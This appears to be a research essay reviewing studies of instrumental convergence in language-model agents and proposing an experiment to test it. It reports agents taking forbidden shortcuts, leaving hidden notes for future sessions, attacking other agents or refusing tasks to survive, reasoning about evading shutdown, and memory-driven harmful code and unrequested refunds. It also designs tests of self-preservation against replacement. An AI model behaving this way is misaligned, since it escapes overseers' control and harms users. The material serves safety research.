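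Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced none. All the models had a useful shortcut available, so usefulness alone can't explain which ones took it. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, repeating the blocked condition produced 13 shortcuts in 18 attempts. Adding either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report that the task was blocked cut this to four.

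One of the seven tasks concerned memory. An agent handling support tickets could pass information on through an approved queue or leave hidden notes for its future sessions. Hidden notes were rare, since this task and three others together produced only 13 of the 86 cases. The same feature can be harmless or a violation, depending on whether anyone has allowed it.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not think their results confirm instrumental convergence. They recorded actions, not goals, and evidence that a shortcut helps with one task doesn't show that agents with very different final goals would converge on it. They also note that Mia Hopman and colleagues had earlier found that scheming rates were low in realistic settings but very sensitive to prompts that encourage a model to act on its own initiative.

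### Survival without a task

If survival is only a means to other goals, an agent with no goal has no reason to pursue it. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models on a simulated grid without giving them any objective. The agents lost energy with every step and died when it ran out. They could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

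In the harshest trials, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and nothing to gather. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%.

The percentages and the spread of the results imply only six trials per model, so GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

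Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models acquire habits of survival from training on large amounts of text. That would point to a shared origin rather than instrumental convergence, since these agents had no goal that survival would serve. Characters in human writing often fight over scarce food, and a model given a similar situation may continue the story in the usual way.

A second experiment did give agents a goal, which was to fetch treasure along a path that was either safe or crossed lethal poison. Three models always obeyed when the path was safe but only a third of the time when it was poisoned, while three others always obeyed on both. Masumori and Ikegami describe this as choosing self-preservation over the task. However, the most obedient models made only about half as much progress on the poisoned path as on the safe one, presumably because they died on the way. If no agent could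 reach the treasure alive, refusing to go did very little harm to the task.

### Training for rewards

Agents in Hyperagents spread their features by getting high scores, so it matters whether pursuing a score makes instrumental behaviour more likely in general. The nearest evidence comes from training a model's weights. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think from successive stages of its training, the last of which was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

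The test used 76 prompts about behaviours such as evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and hiding unwanted actions. Another language model judged whether each response contained instrumental reasoning. The share that did was 25.0% after training on example answers and 38.2% after training on preferences between answers. It peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% by the end. For a larger version of the model, the rate started at 35.5% and ended at 22.4%.

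The final decline is more reliable than the peak. Between the first version and the last, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental reasoning and only three started. At the peak, a second judge agreed with the first on just 55% of the responses. Alparslan and colleagues caution that they measured what the model wrote, which may not reflect an internal goal.

Still, if optimising for a score generally produced instrumental reasoning, the rate should have ended higher than it started. The same model gave very different results at different stages of training, so a study of acquired features has to keep the underlying model fixed. Otherwise, researchers may mistake a difference between models for an effect of memory.

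### Does acquired memory lead to worse behaviour?

None of the studies described here tested whether agents that gave themselves memory, self-monitoring or budget tracking were more likely to seek resources or resist shutdown. The closest evidence is about memory and safety more broadly.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work on real software problems for three rounds and summarise the strategies it had learned. They then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies. With them, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

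They also gave seven leading models records of past successes and failures in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Several models, including GPT-5, acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases by repeating whatever had earned good feedback before. For example, a customer service agent might offer refunds nobody had requested because refunds had pleased earlier customers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a later test of the same problem that also counts unsafe responses.

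In these experiments, the contents of the memory changed the agents' behaviour. An agent with notes full of successful coding strategies may treat every request as a coding problem, without any instrumental reasoning about resources or survival. Shao and colleagues also used memory systems that people had designed, so their results do not show that an agent's decision to build a memory is a warning sign.

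### A better test

Offering agents extra rounds would show more if the rounds came at a price and sometimes had no use. The test could go like this:

1. Evolve agents in separate runs on several unrelated objectives. Start them without a memory, and use several language models to write the edits.
2. Late in each run, record which features the newest agent has and whether their code actually runs.
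3. Offer the agent extra rounds in exchange for points off its final score.
4. Restore the agent to its earlier state and repeat the offer in a situation where extra rounds can't help.

At least one objective should have an end point, such as passing a fixed list of checks, after which the agent gains nothing from more rounds. More rounds also stop helping in long runs, since Zhang and colleagues report that improvement levels off within a few hundred rounds.

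Suppose each extra round is worth 1 point while an agent is still improving, and the agent can trade 4 points for six more rounds. Accepting gains it 2 points if it is still improving and loses it 4 if it has finished. The researcher should also vary the number of points required. An agent that gives up 8 points for six useful rounds ends up 2 points worse off, which would suggest that it either has misjudged their value or is treating rounds as worth having for their own sake. Offering the rounds for no points would be another helpful check. Tarsney's results favour accepting more power when the agent gives up nothing for it, so an agent that declines free and useful rounds may not have understood the offer.

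The basic measure is:

instrumental sensitivity = share that accept when extra rounds help − share that accept when they can't

By the same calculation, the permitted shortcut in *Instrumental Choices* gives 8.1% − 0.5%, or 7.6 percentage points. To find out whether memory is a proxy, the researcher would take agents with similar scores and compare the sensitivity of those with and without memory. If 60% of agents with memory accept useful rounds and 5% accept useless ones, their sensitivity is 55 points. If the figures for agents without memory are 30% and 5%, their sensitivity is 25 points, so memory is associated with a sensitivity 30 points higher.

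These are some possible results, using invented numbers. Each pair gives the agents with the feature first and those without it second:

| Accept useful rounds | Accept useless rounds | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | 5% and 5% | The feature forecasts resource seeking where it pays |
| 60% and 60% | 5% and 5% | Agents seek resources as a means, but the feature doesn't help to forecast it |
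| 60% and 30% | 60% and 30% | The feature goes with accepting any offer, which is probably a habit |
| 30% and 60% | 5% and 5% | Agents with the feature need fewer resources, so it is a sign of efficiency |
| 5% and 5% | 5% and 5% | Agents rarely seek resources even when it pays, so the feature is not a warning sign here |

The first result would support convergence only if it held across objectives and language models. It would also be fairly harmless, because an agent that accepts a permitted offer that raises its score is just doing its task well. The researcher should therefore repeat the offer with an instruction not to take extra rounds. If the feature also predicts acceptance under that instruction, that would be a reason for concern.

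Similar choices could test for self-preservation and goal protection. To test for self-preservation, the researcher could let an agent give up resources to stop a new version from replacing it, when the new version pursues the same objective equally well. Giving up resources would then protect the agent without helping its objective. To test for goal protection, the researcher could announce a change of objective and let the agent give up resources to keep the old one. In both tests, the agent should control only a decoy inside a sealed environment.

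Budget-tracking code reads the number of remaining rounds, which makes an agent more likely to notice an offer of rounds, so a link between the two would be unsurprising. The evidence for instrumental convergence would be stronger if budget tracking also predicted resistance to replacement.

If memory does predict these choices, the researcher could investigate why by repeating the offers to copies of the same agents, some with their notes erased and others with the whole memory tool removed. If erasing the notes changes the choices, the content of the notes is responsible, as it probably was in the study by Shao and colleagues. If neither change affects the choices, something else, such as the language model, probably produced both the memory and the choices. Memory could still be a useful warning sign then, but only among agents in which it is linked to the choices in the same way.

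The main obstacle is the number of runs required. Suppose that 15% of agents with a feature break the rule against extra rounds, compared with 5% of agents without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a test would need about 140 independent agents in each group. Agents from the same run share ancestors, so the test would need about 280 separate runs, and more if few agents lack the feature.
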